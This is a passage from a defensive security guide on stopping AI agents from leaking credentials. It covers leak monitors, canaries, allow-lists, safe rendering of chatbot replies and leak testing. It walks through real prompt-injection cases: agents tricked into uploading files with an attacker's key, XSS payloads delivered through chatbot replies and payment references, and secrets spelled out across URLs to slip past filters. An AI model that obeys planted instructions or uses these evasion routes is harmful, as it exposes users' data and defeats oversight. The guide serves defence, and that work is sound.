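Before the shop's server runs a tool call or sends a reply, it can search the outgoing text for the same live credentials it looks for in incoming text. A match here is more serious than one in a tool result, because the credential has got past the input filter and the model is passing it on. The server should therefore block the whole action instead of replacing the string with a marker, and log which credential matched but not its value.

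The check has to run before a credential broker adds the real token, or every legitimate request will match. Scripts need a separate check, because a script can assemble a request that never appears in the model's text. A network proxy can inspect these requests if it can decrypt them.

Some chat windows display a reply while the model is still writing it. If the server searches each piece of the reply separately, it will miss a token split across two pieces. To catch a 22-character token, the server has to hold back the last 21 characters until more text arrives.

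String matching finds a credential only in the forms it looks for, so it can miss one that the model encodes, describes in words or spreads over several turns. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude followed those instructions in 24 of 25 attempts, and a search for the plain credentials could have missed all 24.

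Splitting a secret into pieces also makes it harder to recognise in outgoing requests. When Lan and colleagues asked for the secret whole, the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. When they asked for four pieces, this fell to 26.3%. Their figure for the first three requests is even lower, which is impossible under their own definition, so the exact size of the drop is doubtful. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, as the agent contacted the server in about 77% of the split runs, compared with 99% of the others. They don't report how often all four pieces arrived.

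### Counting leaked characters

A server can catch a credential sent out in pieces by keeping a running count of how much of it has been revealed. Suppose the customer's token has 22 characters, each chosen at random from 64 possibilities. Each character holds 6 bits, because 2⁶ is 64, so the token holds 132 bits. An attacker who has learned eight characters and their positions still has to guess the other 14, which hold 84 bits.

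| Characters leaked | Bits remaining | Time to try every value at 1,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | About 10²⁹ years |
| 8 | 84 | About 600 trillion years |
| 16 | 36 | About 2 years |
| 18 | 24 | Under 5 hours |
| 20 | 12 | About 4 seconds |

Guessing the rest of a token is practically impossible until most of it has leaked, and then quickly becomes easy. A server that revokes the token after eight characters have leaked therefore acts long before an attacker could guess the rest.

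The server can't count single letters, because almost every reply contains some of the token's letters. It needs a minimum length. In a reply of 2,000 characters, the chance of an accidental match with some three-character piece of a random token can be as high as 14%. With four-character pieces it is at most about 0.2%. A count that ignores shorter pieces might work like this:

1. In the third turn, the agent opens a web address containing four consecutive characters of the token. The count rises to four. The server lets the request through because a single short match may be an accident.
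2. In the seventh turn, the agent writes an email containing four different characters of the token. The count rises to eight, so 48 bits have leaked and 84 remain.
3. The server blocks the email, revokes the token and issues a new one. The characters the attacker has collected are useless against the new token.

The server should count each position in the token once, since repeating the same four characters reveals nothing new. It should also keep the count for the whole login session, because an attacker could reset a per-conversation count by starting another conversation. If many customers' conversations share a token, the server needs one count across all of them.

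This method needs the token in readable form because a hash can only match the complete string. It also misses encoded text and pieces shorter than four characters.

### Estimating leaks without matching strings

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a prototype with three monitors, one of which estimates how much of a secret a conversation has leaked. For each reply, a trained model compares how well the text fits the real secret and 16 decoys. If the real secret fits much better, the reply has probably revealed something about it. The monitor converts the result to bits and adds it to the conversation's total. When the total reaches 90% of a set limit, the monitor removes suspicious text from the reply, and at 100% it blocks the reply.

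With 16 decoys, the score for one turn can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. The researchers used a budget of 10 bits, so the monitor can't react before the third turn and can't stop an agent that prints a whole credential in one turn. The score can also be lower than the actual leak, so the budget doesn't guarantee that at most 10 bits get out.

They tested the monitor on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with between four and eight turns that leaked a little.

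| Method | Attacks detected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string search | 0% | 0% |
| Canaries | 6% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on each turn | 12% | 4% |
| Cumulative score | 90% | 0% |

The cumulative score missed attacks that came early in a conversation and ended before the total reached the threshold. It also covers only one conversation at a time. The test was small, and every conversation contained an attack, so the absence of false blocks is weak evidence that the score would not block long, harmless conversations.

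### Canaries as an alarm

The second monitor in the prototype checks outgoing text for canaries, which here are fake credentials. A legitimate reply should not contain one, so finding one is strong evidence of a leak. Anthropic also used a canary after its phishing exercise. Staff were discussing the prompt that had worked in Slack when someone pointed out that internal agents read Slack, so they added a canary string to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the text.

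A canary has to look real, or an attacker can tell the agent to ignore it. Chauhan and Revankar generate theirs from a statistical model of which characters tend to follow one another in each type of credential. They add random noise to the model so that no single real credential influences it much. The noise protects the real credentials but doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't tell a canary from a real one.

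If the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and an attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

*P* = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a canary that has leaked. With one real credential, four canaries and a 1% miss rate, the chance is about 79%. If a broker keeps all the real credentials out of the context, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 99%.

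The formula fails if the attacker isn't choosing at random. A label such as "order system token", or a tool that visibly uses one string, can reveal which credential is real. Canaries also miss leaks of other secrets, such as a password the user has pasted. The detector may not recognise a canary that the model has encoded or split.

The results depend heavily on these conditions. On a small set of scenarios, the detector caught every leaked canary. Its threshold was set from harmless examples by conformal calibration, which works only if later traffic resembles those examples. On a broader mixture of single-turn attacks, searching the output for canaries raised no false alarms but caught only 30% of attacks.

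### Detection before output

The third monitor examines the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model chooses the next piece of text. If the monitor detects from these numbers that the model is about to use a credential, it can stop the model before it writes anything. This makes the monitor less dependent on the form the output would have taken.

Chauhan and Revankar read the activations in the later layers at the end of the prompt. They don't read them at the credential itself because these models process text in order, so activations there can't reflect a request that comes later. They first record the normal range of activations on 500 harmless prompts. For a new prompt, the monitor measures how far each layer's activations fall outside that range, and a small neural network determines whether to raise an alarm.

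On Qwen-2.5 7B, the monitor scored 0.998 for ranking attacks above harmless prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. The best method that examined the text scored 0.90 and wrongly flagged 9%. The researchers also compared complete systems on single-turn attacks.

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 55% | 8% |
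| Input filter | 60% | 15% |
| Canary search with input filter | 82% | 15% |
| Prototype without activations | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activations only | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

Chauhan and Revankar describe these as controlled laboratory results, and the monitor had an advantage because it was given the location of the credentials in the prompt. The monitor also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A team that runs its own open-weight model can get these, but a team that rents a model through an API normally can't and would have to rely on the provider.

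The study doesn't cover credentials in tool arguments, which the researchers call a severe blind spot. In Silent Egress, the secret left through a tool call in nearly every successful attack, so the 94% may not apply to such attacks.

### Limiting destinations

Limiting where an agent can send requests works even when the server can't recognise the secret. With an allow-list, the agent's software permits requests only to named sites, whatever the text contains. Lan and colleagues compared allow-lists with other defences, testing each in 30 runs against the simplest form of their attack.

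| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Developer's instruction to ignore orders in web text | 66.7% |
| Labels and instruction together | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of domains | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 0% |
| Block on words such as "password" in addresses | 0% |
| Block on random-looking values in addresses | 0% |

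The allow-list result is convincing because the agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs and the software stopped it each time. The other zeros are less convincing. The block on suspicious addresses rejected any path containing the word "collect", which the researchers' own attack used and a real attacker could easily change.

When a block on random-looking values was in place, the agent never tried to send anything, so the block was never tested. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such values because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how it could have known about a check outside its context. The block also applied only to values with more than 4 bits of entropy per character, so it would miss the paper's 20-character sample key, which has about 3.8.

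*CredLeakBench* (2026) found that explicitly checking where an agent sends data can improve both security and the completion of legitimate tasks. But if the check relies on an allow-list, its safety depends on what an attacker can do on the permitted sites.

### When the allowed site is the exit

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's. The code could contact only approved domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, which was approved because the product depends on Anthropic's service.

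In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described how to misuse this domain through Claude's code-running feature. The planted instructions included the attacker's API key and told Claude to use it to upload a file to Anthropic's file storage. The destination was allowed, but the file went to the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake.

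In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described the same weakness there:

1. The victim gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The victim uploads a document from the internet that contains hidden instructions.
3. The victim asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the help of that document.
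4. Cowork uploads the largest file it can find with the attacker's API key, without asking for approval.
5. The attacker opens the file in their own Anthropic account.

PromptArmor demonstrated this with Claude Haiku, which uploaded a loan estimate. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting planted instructions, also uploaded customer records. A file of passwords could have been stolen the same way. Searching the request's headers for the victim's credentials would have found nothing, because the only key there belonged to the attacker.

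Anthropic now describes an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because it gives access to every function the domain offers. To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to the Anthropic API only if they carry that machine's session token. The proxy rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though they go to an allowed domain. Developers can apply the same idea to other services by restricting the account, path and request type as well as the domain.

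Other allow-lists have failed in simpler ways. Willison describes how the browser tool in Antigravity, Google's coding program, permitted `webhook.site` by default. Anyone can create an address on that site and read the requests sent to it. Salesforce still trusted an expired domain for images, and researchers who bought the domain received customer data. An allow-list also covers only the traffic that passes through it. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Cowork's web search and page fetching bypass its network controls.

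### Checking the exact address

An agent that browses the web can't work from a short list of sites, so OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes checking the whole address. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, built without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can automatically open an address in the index, since that address is unlikely to contain a user's secret. For any other address, the software either has the agent try another site or warns the user.

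An attacker can still extract information through the agent's choice of address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes using 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. The agent spells out a secret by visiting the pages in the order of the secret's characters. Each visit reveals up to about 5.2 bits (log₂ 36), so a 132-bit token would take 26 visits. No address contains any part of the token, so string matching finds nothing. Embrace The Red suggests caching each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would make secrets harder to spell out, because they usually repeat characters.

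A researcher, Ayush Paul, got data out of Claude in a similar way. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's page-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that came from its search tool, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose links led Claude to spell out a user's details letter by letter, and learned the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

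When the software can't determine whether something is safe to send, it can ask the user. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes showing the user what the agent is about to send and asking for confirmation. This is better than asking about the site alone, but confirmation requests become less effective when they are frequent. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests.

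### Link previews in messaging apps

People also talk to agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, many of these apps fetch the page to show a preview with its title and a picture. In Silent Egress, the attacker's text reached the agent through a preview, but previews in messaging apps can also leak data.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how planted text leads an agent to write a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address. The messaging app requests that address to build a link preview, so the attacker can read the data in the site's log even if the user never clicks the link. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed to this attack in its default Telegram setup. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio as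 affected.

An allow-list on the agent's own network connection may not stop data from leaking through a link in a chat message. The agent contacts only Telegram, which the list has to allow, and the messaging app then sends the request to the attacker. The server therefore has to check links inside messages as well as the addresses that the agent opens itself.

Turning off link previews for the agent's messages prevents this leak unless someone clicks the link. OpenClaw has a setting for this on Telegram. Willison (2024) noted that programs posting to Slack can also turn off previews for their own messages.

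An agent can leak data even through a message to the user's own inbox. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an agent that could send emails and Teams messages without approval. According to Willison, opening such an email could load an image from the attacker's server, and the image's address could contain a download link that worked without a login. A check that exempted messages to the user would not have stopped that email.

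## Displaying replies without exposing the reader's session

The page that displays a reply runs in a browser where the reader is logged in, so it can leak more than a link preview, which can leak only what the agent wrote into the link. If the page runs code in the reply as its own, an attacker can access the reader's session through the cross-site scripting route described earlier, even though the model never received the cookie.

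Websites had this weakness long before chatbots, and most of the remedies are also old. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* tells developers to treat the model like any other user, which means never trusting its text as code.

### How a reply becomes code

Web pages use HTML, a language in which tags in angle brackets mark headings, pictures, scripts and so on. A model can write tags, but they remain plain text until a browser interprets them. At the shop, an attack might go like this:

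1. The attacker gets instructions to the model, either by typing them into the chat or by planting them in something the agent reads.
2. The model writes a reply containing a picture tag. The picture doesn't exist, and the tag includes an event handler, a short piece of code for the browser to run when something happens, such as the picture failing to load.
3. The shop's server saves the reply in the conversation history and sends it to the browser of whoever opens the conversation.
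4. The chat page inserts the reply as HTML instead of text. Scripts often do this through a property called `innerHTML`.
5. The browser tries to load the picture, fails and runs the handler. The reader doesn't have to click anything.
6. The browser treats the handler as the shop's own code. The handler can read any cookie without the HttpOnly setting and anything the shop keeps in the page's storage. It can also send requests to the shop's server, and the browser attaches the session cookie to them.

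The attacker can therefore steal the cookie or have the script use the session while the page is open, for example to download the customer's orders or change their email address.

The developer's mistake is in step 4, and it usually comes from trying to display formatted text. Models tend to write in Markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and lists with hyphens, and the page has to convert this to HTML to display it properly. Many converters leave any HTML tags in the text unchanged.

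### Getting someone else to open the reply

To steal anyone else's cookie, the attacker needs another person to open the conversation, and a support chatbot may arrange this on request.

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack on Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers sent a 400-character prompt that began with an ordinary question about a laptop. Lena's answer included a picture that could not load and code to send the reader's cookies to the researchers' server. Lenovo's server saved the answer, and the code ran when the user opened the conversation. If the user then asked for a human, the support worker's browser also ran the code and sent the worker's session cookies to the researchers.

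Cybernews says an attacker could have used those cookies to enter the support system as the worker, but doesn't describe doing so. It also suggests that an attacker might have been able to run system commands and install backdoors, though it did not try this. That would probably have required another flaw, because browsers normally confine a page's scripts to the page.

Lenovo's systems did not remove code from the chatbot's replies before displaying them. The cookies that the script read must also have lacked the HttpOnly flag. Lenovo had already taken steps to protect its systems by the time Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) covered the findings that August. The company told Cybernews that it had made corrections but did not say what they were.

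Quarkslab, a security company, had no support worker to call on in a 2026 red-team exercise, a simulated attack that a customer had commissioned. It attacked the customer's live system but published the details using a mock medical assistant. The team began with a low-privileged account and combined four weaknesses:

1. The page displayed the model's replies as HTML, and no adequate CSP stopped a script in a reply from running.
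2. The application kept its JWT in a cookie without HttpOnly, so the script could read it.
3. Each conversation had a predictable address.
4. The server returned a conversation to any logged-in user who requested that address, without checking whose it was.

With the first two alone, the researchers could steal only their own cookie. The other two let them send a colleague or an administrator a link to the conversation, although the application had no button for sharing one. When the victim opened the link, the script sent the victim's JWT to the researchers, who could then log in as that person. If the victim was an administrator, they could take over the whole platform. The token in the mock version is valid for eight hours.

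Quarkslab considers encoding and validating every reply the most important fix, followed by a strict Content Security Policy (CSP) and a check on who may open a conversation. The lack of that check was a serious flaw even without the script, because it exposed medical conversations to other users.

### Instructions in documents and payments

An attacker does not need a shared conversation if they can plant the instructions in something the victim's agent reads. The harmful reply then appears in the victim's own conversation, in answer to the victim's question.

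*The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes how the security company Securitum assessed an application with a text editor and an AI agent. The editor safely stored a script as plain text, but when the agent read the text and suggested changes, it output the script as live code. The application cleaned users' input but did not clean the agent's output, so the "Proposed changes" panel ran the script.

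The script took a session identifier from the browser's storage and sent it to an outside server. Hensitskyi refers to local storage in one place and cookie storage in another. The difference affects the fix, because HttpOnly doesn't protect local storage. The agent refused the tester's first requests but complied after a series of more innocent-looking ones. In a real attack, the victim would have to paste or load the attacker's text into the editor, which Hensitskyi describes as possible. Hensitskyi recommends removing scripts and event handlers from the agent's output before displaying it, and using a CSP that blocks inline scripts and limits outgoing connections. The article doesn't include what the application's owner changed.

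Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar flaw at the company's own bank, which had introduced a chatbot that could look up transactions and add payees. The researcher asked it to add a payee whose name contained an image tag, and the reply displayed an image. A filter blocked the best-known event handler but allowed a rarer one, so the researcher was able to run a script within two minutes of opening the chatbot. Because the bank's page had no CSP, the script could load a larger script from an outside server, send authenticated requests to the bank's systems and pass on the responses. In the test, it fetched only the user's email address. According to Positive Security, only multi-factor login still prevented an attacker from emptying the account.

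So far, the attack required victims to paste the attacker's prompt into their own chat. The researchers found two ways around this. In the first, they hid instructions in a PDF invoice as white text on a white background. When a user uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add its payee, the script ran.

The second was the reference text on a bank transfer, which anyone who knows an account number can send. European transfer references hold at most 140 characters and exclude angle brackets, which would stop this attack on an ordinary web page. The researchers split the text across two one-cent transfers, replaced the forbidden characters with stand-ins and had the chatbot restore the originals. In theory, the victim then only had to ask for the month's transactions, but in the published demonstration the user's prompt repeated some of the instructions because the researchers didn't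 want to send many odd payments through a live account. The test shows that a payment reference can carry the code, but not that an ordinary question would run it.

The bank first classified the flaw as "scoped only to your user", meaning that nobody could use it against other customers. It had assumed that the person typing in the chat was the only source of the model's instructions. The script could do only what the logged-in user could do, but its text came from whoever had sent the invoice or payment. It ran in the session of the customer who asked about that invoice or payment, so one customer could attack another for a few cents.

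The bank changed its view after the researchers explained this. They had reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and wrote again on 15 July after hearing nothing. Less than three hours later, the bank said it had fixed the problem, and in a quick retest, the chatbot's replies now appeared as encoded text.

### Encoding replies as text

The simplest defence is to make the browser display the reply as text. Encoding does this by replacing the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that stand for them:

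```
The model writes:      Your order arrives on <b>Thursday</b>
The page contains:     Your order arrives on &lt;b&gt;Thursday&lt;/b&gt;
The customer reads:    Your order arrives on <b>Thursday</b>
```

An image tag with an event handler would also appear on the screen as plain text. A script can get the same result by assigning the reply to the `textContent` property, which the browser never parses as HTML. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* advises against encoding the reply before doing this, because the customer would see the HTML codes instead of the characters they represent.

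Most web frameworks encode text by default but have features that skip the encoding, such as `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` in React. Searching the code for the names of these features and for `innerHTML` is a quick way to find places where a reply could run as code.

Ordinary code must do the encoding, because a model won't do it consistently. Before the bank's fix, the chatbot encoded tags in some replies but not in others, depending on the rest of the text. This suggests that the model's output determined whether tags were encoded, so an attacker could influence it.

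Encoding a reply for the body of a page doesn't make it safe to insert into a web address or a script. Those uses need different treatment, and OWASP recommends never placing untrusted text directly in a script. Encoding also removes all formatting, so customers would see the asterisks and hyphens in the model's Markdown.

### Sanitising permitted formatting

If replies need bold text, lists or tables, the page has to accept some HTML. A sanitiser removes any tags and attributes that aren't permitted. The shop could allow paragraphs, bold text, lists, tables and links whose addresses begin with `https:`, and drop event handlers, scripts and embedded frames. Hensitskyi and OWASP suggest DOMPurify, a free sanitiser that runs in the browser.

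The page should convert the reply from Markdown to HTML, sanitise the result, and then insert it without further changes. If it sanitises before converting, the conversion can create new HTML that nothing has checked. Code that modifies the HTML after sanitising, perhaps to highlight a search term, can create the same risk.

Sanitisers have flaws too. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation ('Cross-site Scripting')* lists an advisory of 15 June 2026 about a mode of DOMPurify that could leave executable code in place. A developer who never updates DOMPurify may be relying on a version that attackers know how to bypass.

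Browsers have begun to include a sanitiser, which they can update along with the rest of their code. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced that Firefox 148 was the first to ship the standard version, `setHTML()`, which sanitises HTML as it inserts it. web.dev's *New to the web platform in February* lists support in version 146 of Chrome and Edge, but none in Safari. Until Safari adds it, a public website needs a library such as DOMPurify for some of its visitors.

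A related browser feature, Trusted Types, makes `innerHTML` and similar properties reject plain strings, so a developer can't insert an unsanitised reply by accident. OWASP calls it one of the few controls that eliminate whole classes of cross-site scripting in the browser. The site turns it on through its CSP, and any code that still inserts plain strings will stop working.

Removing scripts still leaves pictures and links, and a picture's address can carry private data to an attacker, as in the OpenHands attack. Quarkslab found that its customer's assistant would display such a picture, and described how an attacker could use one to send out a summary of a patient's records. The sanitiser should remove pictures unless the agent needs them.

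### Setting a strict CSP

A CSP can stop a script that gets past the sanitiser. Many sites list the servers from which scripts may load, but Weichselbaum, in *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)*, warns that attackers can bypass most policies of this kind. A strict CSP approves individual scripts instead. For the shop, it might look like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
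  script-src 'nonce-RANDOM-VALUE' 'strict-dynamic';
  object-src 'none';
  base-uri 'none';
  img-src 'self';
  connect-src 'self'
```

The nonce is a new random value that the server generates each time it sends the page. The server puts this value on each of its own script tags, and the browser does not run script tags without it. An attacker who plants text in advance can't know the value. The policy also blocks event handlers written inside tags and links that contain code, which covers the methods used in the Lenovo, Quarkslab and bank attacks.

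The last two lines add restrictions that Weichselbaum's basic policy lacks. They let the page load images only from the shop's own site and let its scripts contact only that site. Without them, a reply containing no script could still leak data through an image.

A strict CSP fails if one of the page's trusted scripts turns the reply into a new script. Weichselbaum gives the example of `.html()`, a function in the older library jQuery that creates any scripts it finds in the text it receives. With `'strict-dynamic'` in the policy, the browser trusts scripts that a trusted script creates, so a chat page that displayed replies through `.html()` could run an attacker's code. The policy also does not protect a reader who clicks a link to the attacker's site.

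W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, says a CSP is no substitute for encoding and is "not intended as a first line of defense". Adding one to an old site can take a lot of work, because the browser will also block the site's own event handlers until developers rewrite them. Browsers can first run the policy in a mode that only reports what it would block. Once the old code is gone, a report of a blocked script on the chat page may mean someone is trying this attack.

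### What HttpOnly leaves open

HttpOnly would have stopped the scripts in the Lenovo and Quarkslab cases from reading the session cookie. It would not have stopped them from running. MDN's *Set-Cookie header* notes that the browser still sends an HttpOnly cookie with requests that a script makes. At the shop, a script in a reply could therefore do the following:

1. It asks the shop's server for the customer's order history.
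2. The browser attaches the session cookie, as it does for the page's own requests.
3. The server finds a valid session and returns the orders.
4. The script reads the orders and sends them to the attacker.

The bank attack worked this way. Its script never read a cookie, so HttpOnly would have made no difference to it.

HttpOnly limits how long an attacker can use the session. Someone who has copied the cookie can keep using the session after the victim closes the page, whereas a script normally stops when the page closes. Some actions take only a second but have lasting effects, such as changing the account's email address or adding a payee, so the server should require the second factor again before allowing them.

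Developers sometimes forget to set HttpOnly when they create a cookie. According to MDN, browsers that support the `__Host-Http-` prefix reject any cookie whose name begins with it unless the cookie has HttpOnly. These browsers also require the Secure setting, which keeps the cookie off unencrypted connections, and return the cookie only to the exact host that set it. Other browsers ignore the prefix and accept the cookie anyway. The SameSite setting, which was also missing in the Quarkslab case, limits requests from other sites, so it offers little help against a script running on the site itself.

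### Checking who may open a conversation

The server has to check on every request, including those for attachments and exports, that the user owns the conversation. Long random conversation numbers are harder to guess, but they don't replace this check, since people paste links containing them into emails and support tickets.

This check would have stopped Quarkslab's researchers from sending the script to ordinary users through a link. It would not have helped Lenovo, where the support worker was allowed to open the conversation, or the bank, where the script ran in the victim's own chat. An administrator with permission to review all conversations would also pass the check. If the application has a sharing feature, the check must also admit invited readers, who then depend on the other controls.

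### Staff consoles and log viewers

Besides the chat window, a conversation may appear in a support console, a moderation queue, an analytics dashboard and the model provider's log viewer. Different teams or companies often build these, so a safe chat window doesn't protect people who read the conversation elsewhere. Staff accounts also tend to have access to many customers' data, which makes them more attractive targets.

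Positive Security found this risk by accident when the bank's system automatically forwarded one of the researchers' test conversations to an employee. If the staff console also displayed replies as HTML, the script might have run there with the employee's permissions, but the researchers did not test this.

Safety measures can make staff more likely to open a malicious reply. In the log-viewer attack described earlier, a developer triggered the leak by investigating the blocked reply. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* points out that a user's complaint can have the same effect. In one example, Perplexity removed a malicious picture and left an oddly empty answer, which a user might well mark with a thumbs-down. That could send the original reply to a reviewer whose log viewer displays the picture.

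The viewer leaked data through an image URL, without running code, so it exposed the reply's contents but not the developer's session. PromptArmor found the same weakness in OpenAI's preview screens for people building agents and in a starter app OpenAI supplied to developers. PromptArmor reported it on 17 November 2025, and Bugcrowd, which handled reports for OpenAI, closed the case as not applicable on 4 December. OpenAI said it hadn't seen the report until PromptArmor published, and reopened the case on 22 January 2026 to work on a fix.

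A log viewer should display replies as plain text by default, because investigators need to read exactly what the model wrote and formatting can hide part of it. If a support console needs formatting, the developer should apply the same sanitiser and a strict CSP.

Cybernews recommends cleaning replies before storing them, while OWASP recommends encoding text as close as possible to where it appears. Encoding at display is safer because it also covers replies stored before the flaw was fixed, and the right encoding depends on how the page uses the text. Cleaning stored copies can help when another company's viewer displays them, but it changes the record that investigators may later need. A developer can keep the original in a restricted store and send the cleaned copy elsewhere.

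### Cleaning a reply while it arrives

If a chat page displays a reply as the model writes it but cleans only the finished reply, the browser may act on the uncleaned text during the several seconds before it is cleaned.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes such a gap in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant that can read a user's work email and files. The attack went as follows:

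1. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contains a search query, which Copilot follows as instructions.
2. Copilot finds an email and writes a picture tag with the email's subject line in the address.
3. While the reply is still arriving, the browser interprets the tag and requests the picture.
4. Copilot finishes, and Microsoft's software turns the whole reply into plain text. The request has already left.

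Microsoft's page had a CSP that blocked pictures from unknown sites but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has an image search feature that fetches a picture from a given address to analyse it. The researchers had the browser send Bing the address of a picture on their own server, with the subject line included in that address. The CSP permitted the browser's request to Bing, and it has no control over requests from Bing's servers.

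The attack took emails and files but did not expose a session cookie. However, an email's subject line can contain a credential, such as the one-time login code in Varonis's example. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it. The Next Web reports that Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use.

To close the gap, a page has to clean the text before each update to the display. Cleaning every new piece separately isn't enough, because a tag, like a token, can be split across two pieces:

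```
First piece:     Your order arrives on <
Second piece:    b>Thursday</b>
```

When a reply arrives in pieces, an opening HTML tag can be split between two of them. A filter that looks for whole tags could pass both pieces, and the page might then join them into working HTML. Each time a piece arrives, the page should add it to the text so far, convert and sanitise all of that text again, and replace what is on the screen. For a reply of 2,000 characters that arrives in 200 equal pieces, this means processing about 200,000 characters, which is little work for a modern browser. A simpler option is to display the reply as plain text until it is complete, then add the formatting.

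Varonis also advises checking whether each site the CSP allows has features that fetch a user-supplied address. Image search, link previews and translation tools may do this. If the page needs only one image server, the developer can name that server instead of allowing a company's whole domain.

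## Testing whether an agent leaks

A developer who has added brokers, filters and a safe chat page still has to test whether they work together in the finished agent. One way is to plant a different canary everywhere a credential could enter, use the agent as customers and attackers would, and search all the output for the canaries.

### Planting canaries and running the test

In a live system, a canary raises an alarm. In a test, it can also identify the path a leak took, provided each entry point has its own. The list for the shop might look like this:

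| Entry point | Canary | Likely fault if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming request | Test customer's session cookie | Code copies request data into the context |
| Order tool | Token for the order system | The tool returns headers or a full error message |
| Sandbox | API key in an environment variable | A command lists the variables |
| Printed output | Token in a debugging line | Output goes to the model unfiltered |
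| User's message | Pasted API key | The input filter misses its format |
| Agent's memory | Key from an earlier conversation | The agent saves credentials |
| Second test account | Another customer's token | The agent mixes up customers' data |

Printed output needs its own canary because Chen and colleagues found it behind most careless leaks in agent skills.

The canaries should have the length, prefix and randomness of real credentials. A model may treat a string containing the word "FAKE" differently from a real token, and a pattern filter may not recognise it. The developer also has to add the test cookie and the order token to the list of live values that the shop's filters search for, or the test will understate how well the filters work. The pasted key stays off that list, as a real customer's key would.

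The test could then go as follows.

1. Run a positive control. Replace the model with a short script that sends every canary through every exit in plain text, in Base64 and in pieces, with the shop's own filters off. If the search misses a canary at some exit, a clean result there means nothing.
2. Give the agent ordinary tasks, including some in which a tool fails or the login expires.
3. Ask for the cookie, the headers and the configuration directly. Vary the wording, and sometimes ask for harmless details at the same time.
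4. Plant instructions in every page, file and message that an outsider could write. They should direct the agent to send a credential to a server that the developer controls.
5. After each run, record which canaries reached the context, which ones left and by which exit, and whether the agent finished the legitimate task. Reset the agent's memory before the next run.

A canary that reaches the context but goes no further still counts as a finding. The model's behaviour or an output check stopped it that time, but a better-worded attack might get past both. The broker probes by Kenney and colleagues checked only whether credentials were present and didn't try to extract any. That suits a design meant to keep credentials out entirely, but an agent whose context may contain credentials also needs to be tested with extraction attacks.

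The planted instructions need a control too, so the developer should first run them against a copy of the agent with its defences off. If they fail there, their failure against the defended agent doesn't show that the defences work.

### Scoring every exit

In AgentLeak, a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios by El Yagoubi and colleagues, checking only the final reply misses many leaks and can make a defence look better than it is. The scenarios typically gave agents 29 private fields, of which the task needed three. An output filter cut leaks in the final reply from 48% of runs to 1%, but private data still appeared in agents' messages to each other or their shared memory in 31% of runs, the same as without the filter.

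In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents put private data they didn't need into calls to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. For every model, such data appeared in tool calls or logs but not in the reply in more than 65% of scenarios.

The results in AgentLeak are also a reason to test ordinary tasks. Private data appeared in the final reply in 26.6% of runs without an attacker, compared with 28.4% and 26.8% at the two levels of attack. AgentLeak reports that attacks succeeded about 80% of the time, but it counts any leak of a private field during an attacked run as a success, so that figure doesn't show how many leaks the attacks caused.

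Searching for canaries found only 8% of the leaks in AgentLeak's labelled test data but raised no false alarms. Most of the leaks were paraphrases, such as a diagnosis reworded. A session cookie is useless when paraphrased, so canary searches should work much better for credentials, as long as they also cover encoded and split values.

### CredLeakBench: counting refusals as well as leaks

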